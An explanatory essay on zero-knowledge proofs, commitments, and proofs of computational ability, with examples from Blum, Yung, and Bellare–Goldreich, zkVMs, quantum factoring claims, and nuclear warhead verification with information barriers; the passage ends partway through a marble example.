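# Zero-knowledge and cryptographic methods for proving a capability without disclosing it

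## What does it mean to prove something without revealing it?

Coercion means threatening harm to make another party act or refrain from acting. A threat works only if its target believes that the coercer can carry it out. Showing the enemy a new tank or missile is seldom a problem, since the weapon still works once the enemy has seen it. Other capabilities depend on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully in the 1960s but kept this secret, because the Soviet navy could respond by building quieter boats. The Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the capability, and the United States needed years to regain some of what it had lost.

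The owner of such a capability can say nothing, which protects the capability but puts no pressure on the target. It can claim to have the capability, but the target will probably assume it is bluffing. Or it can demonstrate the capability, which is convincing but may also show the target how to counter or copy it. States sometimes accept that risk. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more willing to signal a secret capability when it could potentially be duplicated and when the rival's ability to counter it is in doubt. Deception is another option. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how. This revealed the effect and hid the mechanism, but it relied on lies that the Soviets might have seen through.

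Cryptography offers an honest way to make the same separation. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party, the prover, convinces another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Usually the prover holds a witness, a secret that makes the statement true, such as the factors of a large number. Computer scientists developed the theory in the 1980s for secure communication, not for threats between states. The theory builds on a simpler device, the sealed envelope.

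### Commitments

A commitment is a sealed value that its author cannot later change. Stanford's lecture notes on cryptography compare it to a locked, opaque box that one party sends to another before sending the key. The box must be hiding, which means that the recipient learns nothing about the contents until the key arrives. It must also be binding, which means that the sender can open it to only one value, whatever key it sends.

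A hash function supplies a digital version of the box. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files that give the same string. To commit to a message m, the prover picks a long random number r, computes the hash H(m, r) and hands over the result. To open the commitment, the prover reveals m and r, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. The random number matters when the message comes from a short list. Without it, a verifier who knew that the message was either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which one matched. The commitment is binding because a prover that wanted to switch messages would have to find a second pair of values with the same hash, which is called a collision. The security argument in another set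 of Stanford notes treats the hash as a perfectly random function. This idealisation, called the random oracle model, is controversial because no real hash function is random.

The AI company Anthropic uses such commitments for software flaws that its models find. Its public ledger lists a hash of each finding's details. Until the maintainer of the affected software has heard of the flaw, the entry shows only that hash and a date. When the details come out, anyone who has them can check that they match the hash. A match shows that Anthropic hasn't changed what it wrote, but not that the finding is correct. It also doesn't prove the listed date, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first appeared on the page. Outsiders can be sure only that the details existed by the day they could first see the hash.

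A commitment proves nothing about its contents until its owner opens it, which reveals the secret. The coercer needs a way to convince someone that the commitment contains the right sort of thing while keeping most of it hidden.

### Interactive proofs and the simulator

An ordinary proof reveals more than the fact it proves. One way to prove that a number is composite is to show its factors, but this also tells the reader what they are. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989; first version 1985) replaced the written proof with an interactive proof, a conversation in which the verifier asks random questions that the prover cannot predict and accepts a tiny chance of error.

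Such a conversation is a proof if it meets two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, the verifier always or almost always accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept except with a small, known probability. The verifier does not have to trust the prover or know what program the prover runs. It only has to trust that its own coin tosses are random, and it can make the chance of error as small as it likes by repeating the protocol.

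Zero-knowledge is the third condition, and it protects the prover. The verifier must learn nothing except that the statement is true, even if it breaks the rules to try to learn more. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example that shows why the condition must cover verifiers that break the rules. For a large number x, a number y is a "square modulo x" if the square of some whole number leaves the remainder y when divided by x. Someone who knows the factors of x can easily tell squares from non-squares, but nobody knows a fast method for the hard cases without the factors.

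Suppose the prover wants to show that y is not a square modulo x. The verifier picks a random z, flips a coin, and sends either z² or y·z², reduced modulo x. The prover must say which it received. If y is not a square, then z² is a square and y·z² is not, so a prover who knows the factors of x answers correctly every time. If y is a square, both messages are random squares, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all n rounds is 1 in 2ⁿ.

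An honest verifier learns nothing from the answers, because it tossed the coin and already knows them. But a dishonest verifier can send a number of its choice, such as 42, and the prover's reply will reveal whether 42 is a square modulo x, which the verifier may have been unable to work out itself. The protocol is therefore not zero-knowledge, even though it is complete and sound.

To show that a protocol leaks nothing, even to a verifier that cheats, cryptographers use a hypothetical program called a simulator, which produces fake records of the conversation without the witness or any contact with the prover. A judge then receives one record, real or fake, and has to say which it is. If no judge working in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than guessing, the real conversation gave the verifier nothing that it could not have produced alone by running the simulator. *The Theory of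 Minimum-Knowledge Protocols* (Haber, 1987) explains the intuition informally, saying that one gains no knowledge from a message that one could have computed oneself. A random string is the simplest example, because the receiver could have generated it by tossing coins.

The full definition in Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson's *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* requires a simulator for every efficient strategy a verifier might follow. Sending 42 is one such strategy. Nobody knows how to build a simulator for it, because the simulator would have to determine whether 42 is a square.

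### A worked example: Blum's protocol

Manuel Blum presented a protocol at the 1986 International Congress of Mathematicians that illustrates all of this with very little mathematics. It uses a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the lines that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start. A proposed route is easy to check, but finding one in a large graph can be extremely hard, and no fast general method is known. The prover and the verifier both have the graph, and the prover claims to know a Hamiltonian cycle in it.

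In Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, each round runs as follows.

1. The prover puts the names of the n points into n boxes in a random order. For every pair of these boxes it prepares a further box, containing a 1 if a line joins the two points and a 0 if not. It locks all the boxes and presents them.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks to see either the graph or the cycle.
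3. If the verifier asked for the graph, the prover opens every box, and the verifier checks that the contents describe the agreed graph correctly. If the verifier asked for the cycle, the prover opens only the n pair boxes that lie along its route, and the verifier checks that each holds a 1 and that together they form one closed loop through all n positions. The boxes with the names stay locked.

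Suppose a map has five towns, A to E, and seven roads: AC, CE, EB, BD, DA, AB and CD. The prover's secret is the round trip A–C–E–B–D–A, which anyone could find with five towns but which could be very hard to find with five thousand. The prover uses 5 boxes for the town names and 10 for the pairs of towns, and 7 of those 10 hold a 1 because a road joins the pair. If the verifier asks for the graph, the prover opens all fifteen boxes, which show only the road map the verifier already had, in a scrambled order. If the verifier asks for the cycle, it sees five 1s that form a loop but doesn't learn which towns they join. On a computer, each box is a commitment.

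A prover who knows no Hamiltonian cycle can prepare the boxes in two ways. It can lock up the true graph, but then it can't show a cycle if the verifier asks for one. Or it can lock up an invented graph with an obvious loop, but then it fails if the verifier asks to see everything. No preparation satisfies both requests unless the prover knows a cycle. If the boxes hold the agreed graph and the prover can open a full loop of 1s among them, the names in those boxes give a Hamiltonian cycle. A cheating prover must therefore guess the coin flip in advance, and it passes each round with probability 1/2. It passes all of twenty rounds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. If the verifier wants more certainty, another twenty rounds reduce the probability to about one in a trillion.

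The protocol needs the commitments to be both binding and hiding. Binding prevents a cheating prover from changing the contents of the boxes after hearing the request, and hiding prevents the verifier from reading the names along the loop. The prover must also reshuffle in every round, because a verifier who saw both the graph and the cycle in the same set of boxes would learn the secret.

The verifier in Blum's protocol learns nothing about where the cycle is, because a simulator that lacks this information can produce a record that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. The simulator plays both parts. As prover, it flips a coin to choose between a scrambled copy of the true graph and an invented loop of n points, and locks its choice in boxes. It then runs the verifier's own program to get a request. Because the boxes are locked, the program can't distinguish the two cases,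 and half the time it makes the request that the simulator can satisfy. Otherwise, the simulator rewinds the program to the start of the round and tries again. Each round takes two attempts on average, so twenty rounds take about forty.

The simulator can pass the test without the secret because it can rewind the verifier and discard its own failed attempts. A live prover facing a live verifier can do neither, so the simulator does not contradict soundness. A recording of the session therefore convinces nobody else, because the verifier might have made it up. Blum's title plays on this property. For a coercer, this means that the rival cannot pass the proof to a third country, but the coercer cannot use it to impress one either.

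The simulation argument also depends on running the rounds one at a time. If the prover presents all twenty sets of boxes at once and the verifier makes all its requests together, the chance of cheating successfully is the same, but the simulator must guess all twenty coin flips at once. That takes about a million attempts, and the number doubles with each added round. Blum said he did not know how to prove that this faster version is zero-knowledge.

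### From one puzzle to any checkable claim

Blum's protocol matters because so many other claims can be translated into claims about round trips through graphs. NP is the class of statements that have a short witness a computer can quickly check. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is "NP-complete", meaning that a mechanical procedure translates any statement in NP into a graph that has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the statement is true. The same procedure turns a witness for the statement into a cycle in the graph. A prover who knows the two factors of a published number N can convert "I know numbers greater than 1 whose product is N" into a graph, convert the factors into a cycle, and run the protocol.

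Goldreich and colleagues had proved the general result first, using another NP-complete problem, colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each round of their protocol is less likely to catch a cheat, so for a graph with E lines it needs about k·E rounds to match the confidence that Blum's reaches with k. Blum extended the idea to mathematical proofs in general. If a theorem is provable in a standard system of formal logic, and an upper limit on the length of some proof is given, the prover can show that it knows a proof within that limit, and the verifier learns nothing else about the proof. Blum's example was Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had proved at the time.

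A proof of knowledge requires a checkable witness, such as the factors of a given number. Being able to factor any number the verifier sends is a different claim. It needs a proof of ability, a protocol in which the prover solves fresh problems.

All this assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Locked boxes made of mathematics require them, though physical boxes do not. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) shows that if some problems in NP are hard enough in the worst case, then one-way functions must exist for any protocol in a broad family to handle all of NP, even with error rates only slightly better than trivial.

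### Arguments, SNARKs and zkVMs

Soundness, as defined above, holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. Most systems in practical use are arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. Thaler (2022) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument, but finding one takes an enormous amount of computation. Blum's protocol becomes an argument when the boxes are ordinary hash commitments, because a prover that could find hash collisions could prepare boxes that open either way, then choose how to open them after seeing the coin flip. Some other commitments bind even a prover with unlimited computing power, but they hide their contents only from a verifier with limited power. No commitment can both bind and hide against unlimited computing power.

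The choice matters more for a state secret than for a password. A cheating prover has to break the cryptography before the session ends, but a verifier who wants the secret can store the locked boxes and keep trying to open them for decades.

Interaction is also awkward if the prover wants to publish its proof or convince many parties at once. The usual remedy is the Fiat–Shamir step, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. The prover prepares the boxes for all rounds, hashes them together with the statement, and uses the result to determine the verifier's requests. The prover cannot know the hash before fixing the boxes, so the hash can replace the coin. The resulting proof is a file that any number of people can check. However, a cheating prover can now fail in private and try again. A computer can make a million attempts quickly, so twenty rounds are no longer enough, and designers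 aim for error rates far below one in a million.

The Fiat–Shamir step is secure only to the extent that the hash behaves like a random function. Researchers have known for decades that it fails in some contrived protocols, and an attack published in 2025 added some that are a little less contrived. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that he found the result exciting as theory but did not expect it to break anything in use.

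A SNARK, short for "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", is an argument that a computation was done correctly. Translating a long computation into a graph and playing Blum's game on it would produce an enormous file. A SNARK is small, and checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. *zkEVM Interface*, a chapter of an online book about the Ethereum blockchain, gives a few hundred kilobytes as a typical size for a proof about a large computation. A zkSNARK also hides the secret inputs, so the prover can show that a public program gave a certain output without revealing the data it ran on.

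Early users of these methods had to rewrite each program as a system of equations. A zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, instead runs an ordinary program on secret inputs and produces a proof of the result. *Projects That Shaped Modern zkVMs*, by the security firm zkSecurity, traces the idea to a 2013 paper by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza. A zkVM's interface has three functions. The first condenses the program into a short verification key, the second runs the program and returns the output with a proof, and the third checks the proof against the key. Internally, according to *SoK*, a survey of such systems by Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), one layer defines the machine's instructions, another records the program's execution as a set of constraints, and a third turns that record into a proof.

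The name "zero-knowledge" can mislead, because many blockchain systems labelled "zk" do not hide their inputs. Their developers mostly want short proofs and have no secrets to keep. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026) warns that such proofs do not guarantee privacy, which would add complexity and work for the prover. A state that used an off-the-shelf system to protect a secret method could therefore disclose the method along with the proof. The overview also rates poorly tested compilers, the programs that translate human-written code for the machine, as a high concern, because a compiler mistake can leave the verifier checking a valid proof about a slightly different program.

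Even a zero-knowledge proof without any such fault reveals its statement. The verifier in Blum's protocol learns that this particular graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. The mathematician's audience learns that the theorem is true and that a proof exists below a certain length, which may be enough to encourage a competitor to look for one. With a zkVM, the verifier has to know what the program checks, because otherwise the proof doesn't establish any particular claim. If the United States had used a perfect protocol in the 1960s to prove that it could follow Soviet submarines, the method would have stayed secret, but the Soviet navy would have known to start building quieter boats.

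## Can a party prove an ability and not just knowledge of a secret?

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (Yung, 1990) starts from a thought experiment in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) announces that it has an efficient algorithm for factoring large numbers. Cryptologists would be alarmed, because RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on factoring being hard. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. The cryptologists would demand to see the algorithm, and the NSA would refuse because it was classified. Yung presented this scenario at a conference in 1989. A similar situation arose in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use but withheld their methods.

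Normally, someone who finds an attack proves that it works by sharing it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that this is very easy for a complete attack such as the one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, because the discoverer can send the code and anyone can run it and see that it recovers keys. The NSA could not do that. Blum's method for proving a theorem in secret might help, since the NSA could prove that it has an algorithm and a formal proof that the algorithm is correct and fast. But the NSA would need to have both. Yung wanted a protocol that also works for a prover that has only a sealed machine, which takes in problems and gives out answers.

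### Yung's protocol

The obvious test is to send the NSA some numbers and see whether it can factor them. Jøsang (1998), in *A hard problem*, considered how someone who had broken public-key encryption should tell the world, and recommended issuing a warning long before publishing any details. He thought the discoverers could easily make the warning credible by solving challenges from sceptics. However, a sceptic could send a bank's public key as a challenge and use the answer to read the bank's messages. The discoverers could not refuse to factor all keys that are in use, because nobody has a complete list of them.

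Yung's protocol deals with this by making the verifier prove something first. The two parties agree on the size of the numbers, such as 2,048 bits, and the number of rounds, k. Each round has three steps.

1. The verifier picks two large random primes, multiplies them, and sends the product n to the prover.
2. The verifier proves in zero-knowledge that it knows the factors of n.
3. The prover proves in zero-knowledge that it knows them too.

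The verifier accepts if all the proofs succeed. It can produce as many problems as it likes, because multiplying two primes takes a computer almost no time, and it knows each answer in advance. A prover without any special ability sees only n and a proof that reveals nothing about the factors, so it would have to factor n itself.

Steps 2 and 3 both use a subprotocol that Yung took from Martin Tompa and Heather Woll. Suppose n is 77, which is 7 × 11. One party, the examiner, picks 2, squares it and sends 4. Modulo 77, the number 4 has four square roots: 2, 9, 68 and 75. (For example, 9² is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77.) Someone who knows the factors of n can easily compute all four roots, but finding roots without the factors is as hard as factoring n. The other party can therefore show that it knows the factors by showing that it can find a root.

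The party can't just send the root, though. If it replies with 9, an examiner that started from 2 can compute 9 − 2 = 7 and has a factor of 77. A reply of 68 also reveals a factor, while 2 and 75 reveal nothing, so a randomly chosen root reveals the factors half the time. Instead, the party proves in zero-knowledge that it knows a root s of the examiner's number y. It picks a random r and sends r². The examiner flips a coin, asks for either r or r·s, and checks the reply by squaring it. Each of these numbers is random on its own, but a party that could supply both could divide one by the other to get s. Before any of this, the examiner has to prove that it knows a root of the number it sent. Otherwise it could send a number that is not a square and learn something from the response, as in the example of 42 in the earlier protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues.

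Yung's test nests proofs inside proofs. With 40 repetitions at each level, it would require 40 numbers, 2 proofs about each number, 40 squares in each proof, 2 proofs about each square, and 40 coin flips in each of those proofs, for a total of 256,000 coin flips.

### Why the verifier must go first

Step 2 protects the prover. A verifier that submits a bank's public key doesn't know the factors, so it fails step 2 and the prover stops before revealing anything. A verifier that passes step 2 already has the factors, so it can't learn anything about them from step 3. Yung also had a commercial use in mind, in which a customer wants to test a decryption machine before buying it, but the dealer doesn't want the customer to use the test to decrypt messages for free.

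Step 2 must also protect the verifier. Showing the factors would be the simplest way to prove knowledge of them, but it would give the prover the answer. Even a zero-knowledge proof can be risky, because the verifier doesn't know how powerful the prover is. If the verifier's proof used commitments that depended on factoring being hard, a prover with some advantage in factoring might open them and read the factors. Yung therefore recommended a proof that hides the factors perfectly, whatever the prover's computing power. However, such a proof is only an argument, so a verifier with enough computing power could fake it.

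The same danger has reappeared with quantum computers, which can in principle factor large numbers quickly. The owner of one may want to prove to someone with an ordinary computer that the machine is quantum. Phan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Quantumness*, point out that a dishonest verifier could send an RSA key and have the quantum computer break it. Their remedy is much like Yung's, though they do not cite him. The verifier sends the number to be factored along with a non-interactive proof that it already knows the factors. The quantum computer's owner checks the proof, factors the number and sends back the two primes. The concern is partly commercial, as in Yung's example of the dealer. According to *On the Construction of Trapdoor Claw-Free Functions with Certifiable Key* (2026), customers of quantum cloud services will probably run such tests before using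 a service, and the provider needs to ensure that they cannot get useful work out of it during the test.

Sending the answer openly is safe for factoring because a number has only one set of prime factors. It would not be safe for square roots, because a verifier that knew one square root of 4 modulo 77 could factor 77 if the prover sent a different one. For problems with several answers, the prover has to show that it has an answer without revealing it.

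Okamoto, Chaum and Ohta, in *Direct Zero Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power in Five Rounds*, do this with commitments and avoid most of Yung's nested proofs. The verifier sends a problem that it has already solved. The prover solves it too and sends its answer in a commitment, which works like a locked box. The verifier then reveals its own answer, and if the two match, the prover opens the box to show that it already had the answer. If the problem has several answers, the prover locks each in its own box and opens only the one that matches. If the verifier can't produce a correct answer, the prover stops without opening any box. The verifier can send all the problems at once, so the test takes five messages.

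The shorter protocol has a weakness that Yung's does not. A verifier that submits a bank's key gets no answer, but it still receives a commitment to the bank's secret primes, which it may eventually be able to open. Okamoto and colleagues also describe a version with perfectly hiding commitments, but these bind only a prover with limited computing power, which is an awkward assumption about a prover that claims it can break codes.

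### From single answers to a general ability

A correct answer to one problem proves little about ability, especially if the prover had any say in choosing the problem. Smolin, Smith and Vargo (2013) showed this in *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* by "factoring" a 768-bit number and a 20,000-bit number with coin tosses. Peter Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum method for factoring a number N, picks a number *a* and finds how often the remainders repeat when the powers of *a* are divided by N. Most choices of *a* require a large quantum computer. But there is always a choice for which *a*² leaves a remainder of 1, so the remainders repeat after two steps and the quantum part is trivial. For N = 77, one such choice is 34, because 34² = 1,156 = 15 × 77 + 1. The numbers on either side of 34 are 33, which is divisible by 11, and 35, which is divisible by 7, and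 this gives both factors of 77.

The method Smolin and colleagues used to find such a number requires knowing the factors. Once they had the right a, the rest of the quantum computation had a random result, so they replaced the quantum computer with a coin, tossing a penny 20 times for the 768-bit number. They did this to criticise earlier experiments, which had factored numbers no larger than 21 and had all relied to some degree on knowing the answer in advance.

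There are too many numbers of the agreed size for the verifier to test the prover on all of them, so Yung's protocol uses a random sample. The prover cannot know which numbers will be chosen, so it cannot rely on prepared answers, and its success rate on the sample is evidence of its success rate on all numbers of that size. A prover that can factor at most half of them has at most a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of passing 40 out of 40 tests. Allowing for half is generous, because Yung assumed that, for large enough numbers, any efficient method without special help can factor only a tiny fraction.

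A perfect score on 40 problems does not prove that the prover can factor every number. A prover that can solve 90 per cent of such problems would get a perfect score about 1.5 per cent of the time, and one that can solve 99 per cent would get it two times in three. The verifier would need several hundred problems to distinguish 99 per cent from 100. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, since an adversary that can break 90 per cent of keys is about as alarming as one that can break them all.

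The verifier can also tolerate some mistakes. Yung analysed a test in which the prover needs to solve only three quarters of the problems. A prover with a success rate of one half passes a test of k problems with probability at most e^(−k/16), so the verifier needs about 220 problems to reduce its chance of passing to one in a million.

### The extractor

Yung's statistics show how often the prover succeeds, but they don't define what it means to have an ability. Cryptographers define it with the extractor, a hypothetical program like the simulator they use to show that the verifier gains nothing. The extractor has no special ability, but it can run the prover as a black box, sending it messages, reading its replies and restarting it at will. If the extractor can solve the problem with the prover's help, the ability must come from the prover.

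The protocol of Okamoto and colleagues shows how an extractor works. Before the prover sees the problem, it commits to a random mask. It then sends its answer in a locked box, along with the key to the box, scrambled with the mask. It reveals the mask only after the verifier has produced the correct answer. The extractor first runs the protocol honestly, with a problem it has solved, to learn the mask. Then it restarts the prover with the same random choices and sends a problem that the extractor can't solve. The prover again sends a locked box and a scrambled key, but the extractor now knows the mask, so it can unscramble the key and read the answer. A real verifier can't steal answers this way, because it can't restart the prover and an honest prover picks a new mask each time.

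Bellare and Goldreich (2011), in *Proving Computational Ability*, a note that they had finished in 1992, give a general definition. The prover and verifier share an input x, which specifies the kind of problem. For example, x might be a public key, and the problems might be messages to decrypt with that key. There is also a probability distribution D, which describes how often each problem comes up. A verifier tests the ability to solve these problems, with error κ, if it meets two conditions. The first is that some prover can always convince it, which rules out a verifier that rejects everyone. The second is that there is an extractor that works for every prover. Whenever a prover's chance p of convincing the verifier is greater than κ, the extractor can use that prover to solve problems drawn from D, and the expected number of steps is at most

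|x|^c / (p − κ).

Here |x| is the length of x in bits, and c is a constant that must be the same for every prover and every x. The numerator keeps the extractor efficient, since |x|^c grows far more slowly than the time needed to try every possible answer. The denominator means that the extractor must work faster with a more convincing prover. If x is 1,000 bits long, c is 3 and κ is 0, the extractor has a billion steps when the prover always convinces the verifier, and 100 billion when the prover succeeds only 1 per cent of the time. The error κ is the success rate that the verifier is willing to attribute to luck. As p falls towards κ, the time limit grows without bound, and when p is at or below κ, the definition does not guarantee that the extractor will succeed.

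Bellare and Goldreich illustrate the definition with a one-way permutation, which is a one-way function that rearranges all strings of n bits. In their first example, the verifier sends one random string and accepts if the prover finds the string that the function maps to it. This test has error zero, but it establishes only a weak ability. A prover that can reverse the function for only 1 per cent of strings will pass 1 per cent of the time. The extractor can still use this prover because it is allowed to keep drawing new strings until it finds one for which the prover can reverse the function.

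A prover that succeeds 1 per cent of the time might always solve the same 1 per cent of strings, or it might solve any string on one try in a hundred. The extractor must work in either case, so it runs several searches. Some try many strings a few times each, and others try a few strings many times.

In their second example, the verifier sends 2n random strings at once and accepts only if the prover reverses the function for all of them. This is much harder to pass by luck. With n = 100, a prover that solves each string independently would need a success rate of about 93 per cent to pass once in a million attempts. The example therefore establishes what Bellare and Goldreich call a strong ability, meaning that the extractor must solve the problem it is given and can't switch to another. Here the problem is a new block of 2n strings, and the extractor has to reverse the function for at least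 one of them. This is possible because any prover with a reasonable chance of passing must be able to reverse the function for more than half of all strings in at least one of the 2n positions. The chance that a new block contains none of those strings is less than 2⁻ⁿ.

Neither example is zero-knowledge. The prover reverses the function for whatever strings the verifier sends, so a dishonest verifier could send strings it wanted to decode. The definition covers only what the verifier can conclude about the prover. A protocol for the NSA would need to meet this definition and include something like Yung's step 2.

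Bellare and Goldreich also dropped Yung's assumption that the problem is hard. Under their definition, a prover can demonstrate the ability to multiply two numbers, and the extractor can easily meet the time limit because it can multiply them itself. A proof under this definition shows that the prover has an ability, but not that the ability is rare. For a verifier to conclude that a prover who can factor has a rare ability, it must already believe that others are unable to factor.

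### What the test depends on

An ability here means an ability to solve problems from a particular distribution, and a poorly chosen distribution can make a trivial ability look like a great one. In 2024, researchers using a D-Wave quantum device claimed to have factored 2,048-bit RSA numbers. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus*, found that the two primes in each number were only 2 or 6 apart, which real key generation would never produce. Such numbers are easy to factor. For example, 35 is 6² − 1, so its factors are 6 − 1 and 6 + 1. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program for the VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, that factored all ten of the D-Wave numbers on an emulator. It would have taken about 16.5 seconds for each on the original machine.

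They proposed a fairer test. A third party generates random primes of 64 or 128 bits, multiplies them in pairs, discards the primes and gives the products to the experimenters, who must factor ten of them. Like Yung's protocol, this test uses random sampling, but it relies on trust in the third party instead of a proof. A dishonest third party could include a number whose factors it wanted to know, but it would gain little because an ordinary computer can factor numbers this small.

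A badly matched distribution can also hide a real ability. Suppose an intelligence agency could break one RSA key in a thousand because some devices generate weak primes. This could be extremely valuable, but the agency would almost certainly fail a test that required it to factor 40 random numbers. It would do little better if the verifier generated the primes properly, since the test numbers might all lack the flaw. The parties would have to agree on a distribution that included keys from the flawed devices, which would reveal to the verifier where the weakness was.

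The size of the numbers also reveals something about the prover's ability. A prover that factors 1,024-bit numbers has not shown that it can factor 2,048-bit numbers, so the parties have to agree on a size that supports the prover's claim. Jøsang notes that a government would normally not want to admit how large a number it can factor, because other countries would switch to larger numbers.

Yung's protocol also needs problems that the verifier can generate together with their answers. Many problems in cryptography have this property because cryptography is largely built on one-way functions. For example, to test whether a prover can decrypt RSA messages, the verifier encrypts a random message. Yung shows that the verifier can do without the answer if it can prove that it chose the problem at random in the agreed way. This protects the prover because a random problem is very unlikely to be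 one that the verifier had a special reason to want solved.

Some abilities don't meet even this weaker requirement. Many demonstrations of quantum computers use sampling problems, in which the machine has to produce random outputs with particular probabilities. Existing quantum devices can do this, but Phan and colleagues explain that checking the outputs on an ordinary computer typically takes exponential time, so the verifier has no efficient way to mark the answers or prepare them in advance. They leave open how to make such tests zero-knowledge.

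Finally, the definition takes no account of how the prover gets its answers. This lets the NSA keep its algorithm secret and lets the protocol work for the owner of a sealed machine. It also prevents the verifier from telling whether the prover has a new algorithm, a quantum computer or a very large number of ordinary computers. A country with no ability of its own could forward each number to an ally and return the ally's replies. It could also pass the test by spying on the verifier's computer and reading the primes as they were generated. The mathematics doesn't cover this kind of spying because it is based on the assumption that the prover sees only the messages.

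The zero-knowledge guarantee also doesn't cover timing, because the simulator reproduces the messages but not how long the prover took to reply. If the NSA needed two hours for a 1,024-bit number and three for a 2,048-bit one, the verifier would learn how quickly the difficulty grew, which could be a strong hint about the method. The NSA could avoid this by waiting for the same fixed time before every reply. A time limit would be useful to the verifier, since the ability to break a key in an hour is far more threatening than the ability to break it in ten years, but the parties would have to add the limit to the statement being proved.

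Sometimes a verifier mainly cares how the answer was found. Gutmann and Neuhaus wanted to know whether a quantum computer had done the factoring, so their rules also forbid experimenters from simplifying the problem on an ordinary computer first. Exchanging numbers and factors can't enforce that rule, so someone would have to inspect the experiment.

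## How can a warhead be authenticated without revealing its design?

In the protocols described so far, the prover's secret is a number or an algorithm, and the two parties only exchange messages. A nuclear warhead is a physical object, so someone has to measure it. Suppose a state agrees to dismantle 500 warheads and presents 500 sealed containers. The inspector (the verifier) needs to know that each container holds a real warhead. Otherwise the state could destroy 500 dummies and keep its weapons. But the state (the prover) can't let the inspector learn how the warheads are built, since that could help other countries build or counter them.

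Arms control agreements between the United States and Russia have avoided this problem by limiting deployed warheads, which sit on missiles, submarines and bombers that are easy to identify and count. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that a treaty covering all warheads, including those in storage, would require inspectors to check individual weapons.

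There are two ways to authenticate a warhead without revealing its design. In the attribute approach, the parties agree on a few properties that every warhead should have, and the inspector checks for them. One system built in Russia with American help tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its mix of isotopes was suitable for weapons. The weakness is that the host knows exactly what will pass, and could satisfy all three tests with a lump of the right plutonium that isn't part of a weapon.

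The template approach compares each object with a template, a warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile. This approach is harder to fool because the measurements can be much more detailed, but they would also reveal much more about the design if the inspector saw them.

### Information barriers

The traditional solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the warhead, analyses the data internally and shows only a green or a red light. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed such a system in 1988. A later one from Sandia National Laboratories reliably identified several types of weapons and components in tests at Pantex, a US nuclear weapons plant. Russia and China have built their own systems, and Britain and Norway have built theirs jointly.

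Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, point out that an information barrier that both sides trusted would already be a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspector would learn only whether the object passed. But it is difficult to get both sides to trust it. The host worries that the instrument might leak secret data through a channel the host doesn't know about, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged the instrument to pass a fake. *Challenge Measurements for Authentication* (2009) calls this kind of rigging a "hidden switch" and notes that the barrier helps to conceal it, since the inspector can't look at the measurement data.

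In practice the host would probably supply the equipment. The host could then check fairly easily that nothing leaks, but the inspector would find it extremely hard to establish that the light shows the true result. The inspector could choose one of ten instruments at random and take the other nine apart. But a paper by Philippe, Glaser and others in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop on nuclear verification, describes sabotage that even this check could miss. Someone can alter a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, without changing the visible wiring. The alteration might also take effect only under conditions that occur during the inspection, such as a certain temperature. Once the instrument has measured a warhead, it has handled classified data, so the host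 would generally not let the inspector examine it again.

Philippe and colleagues think it may be easier for the inspector to supply the instrument. The host would take custody of it, use it once, and keep it afterward, free to destroy it in testing. The host would commit to the result before examining the instrument, and release the result only when satisfied that the instrument worked as agreed. Even so, a dishonest inspector could build an instrument whose light indicated something other than what was agreed, such as whether the plutonium weighed more than some amount.

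Engineers are still looking for better ways to check such equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), for example, reports a method that caught two kinds of tampering. Another approach avoids collecting the secret data, so the instrument has none to leak.

### Marbles and neutrons

In 2012, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton University and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to authenticate a warhead without revealing its design. They explained the idea with marbles. In a later version of the example, a host claims that two cups contain the same number of marbles, between 1 and 100, and wants to prove this without revealing that the number is 37. The host privately puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets, to bring each total to 100. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in both.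 Each bucket contains 100, as it would for any other starting number, so the inspector learns only that the cups match.

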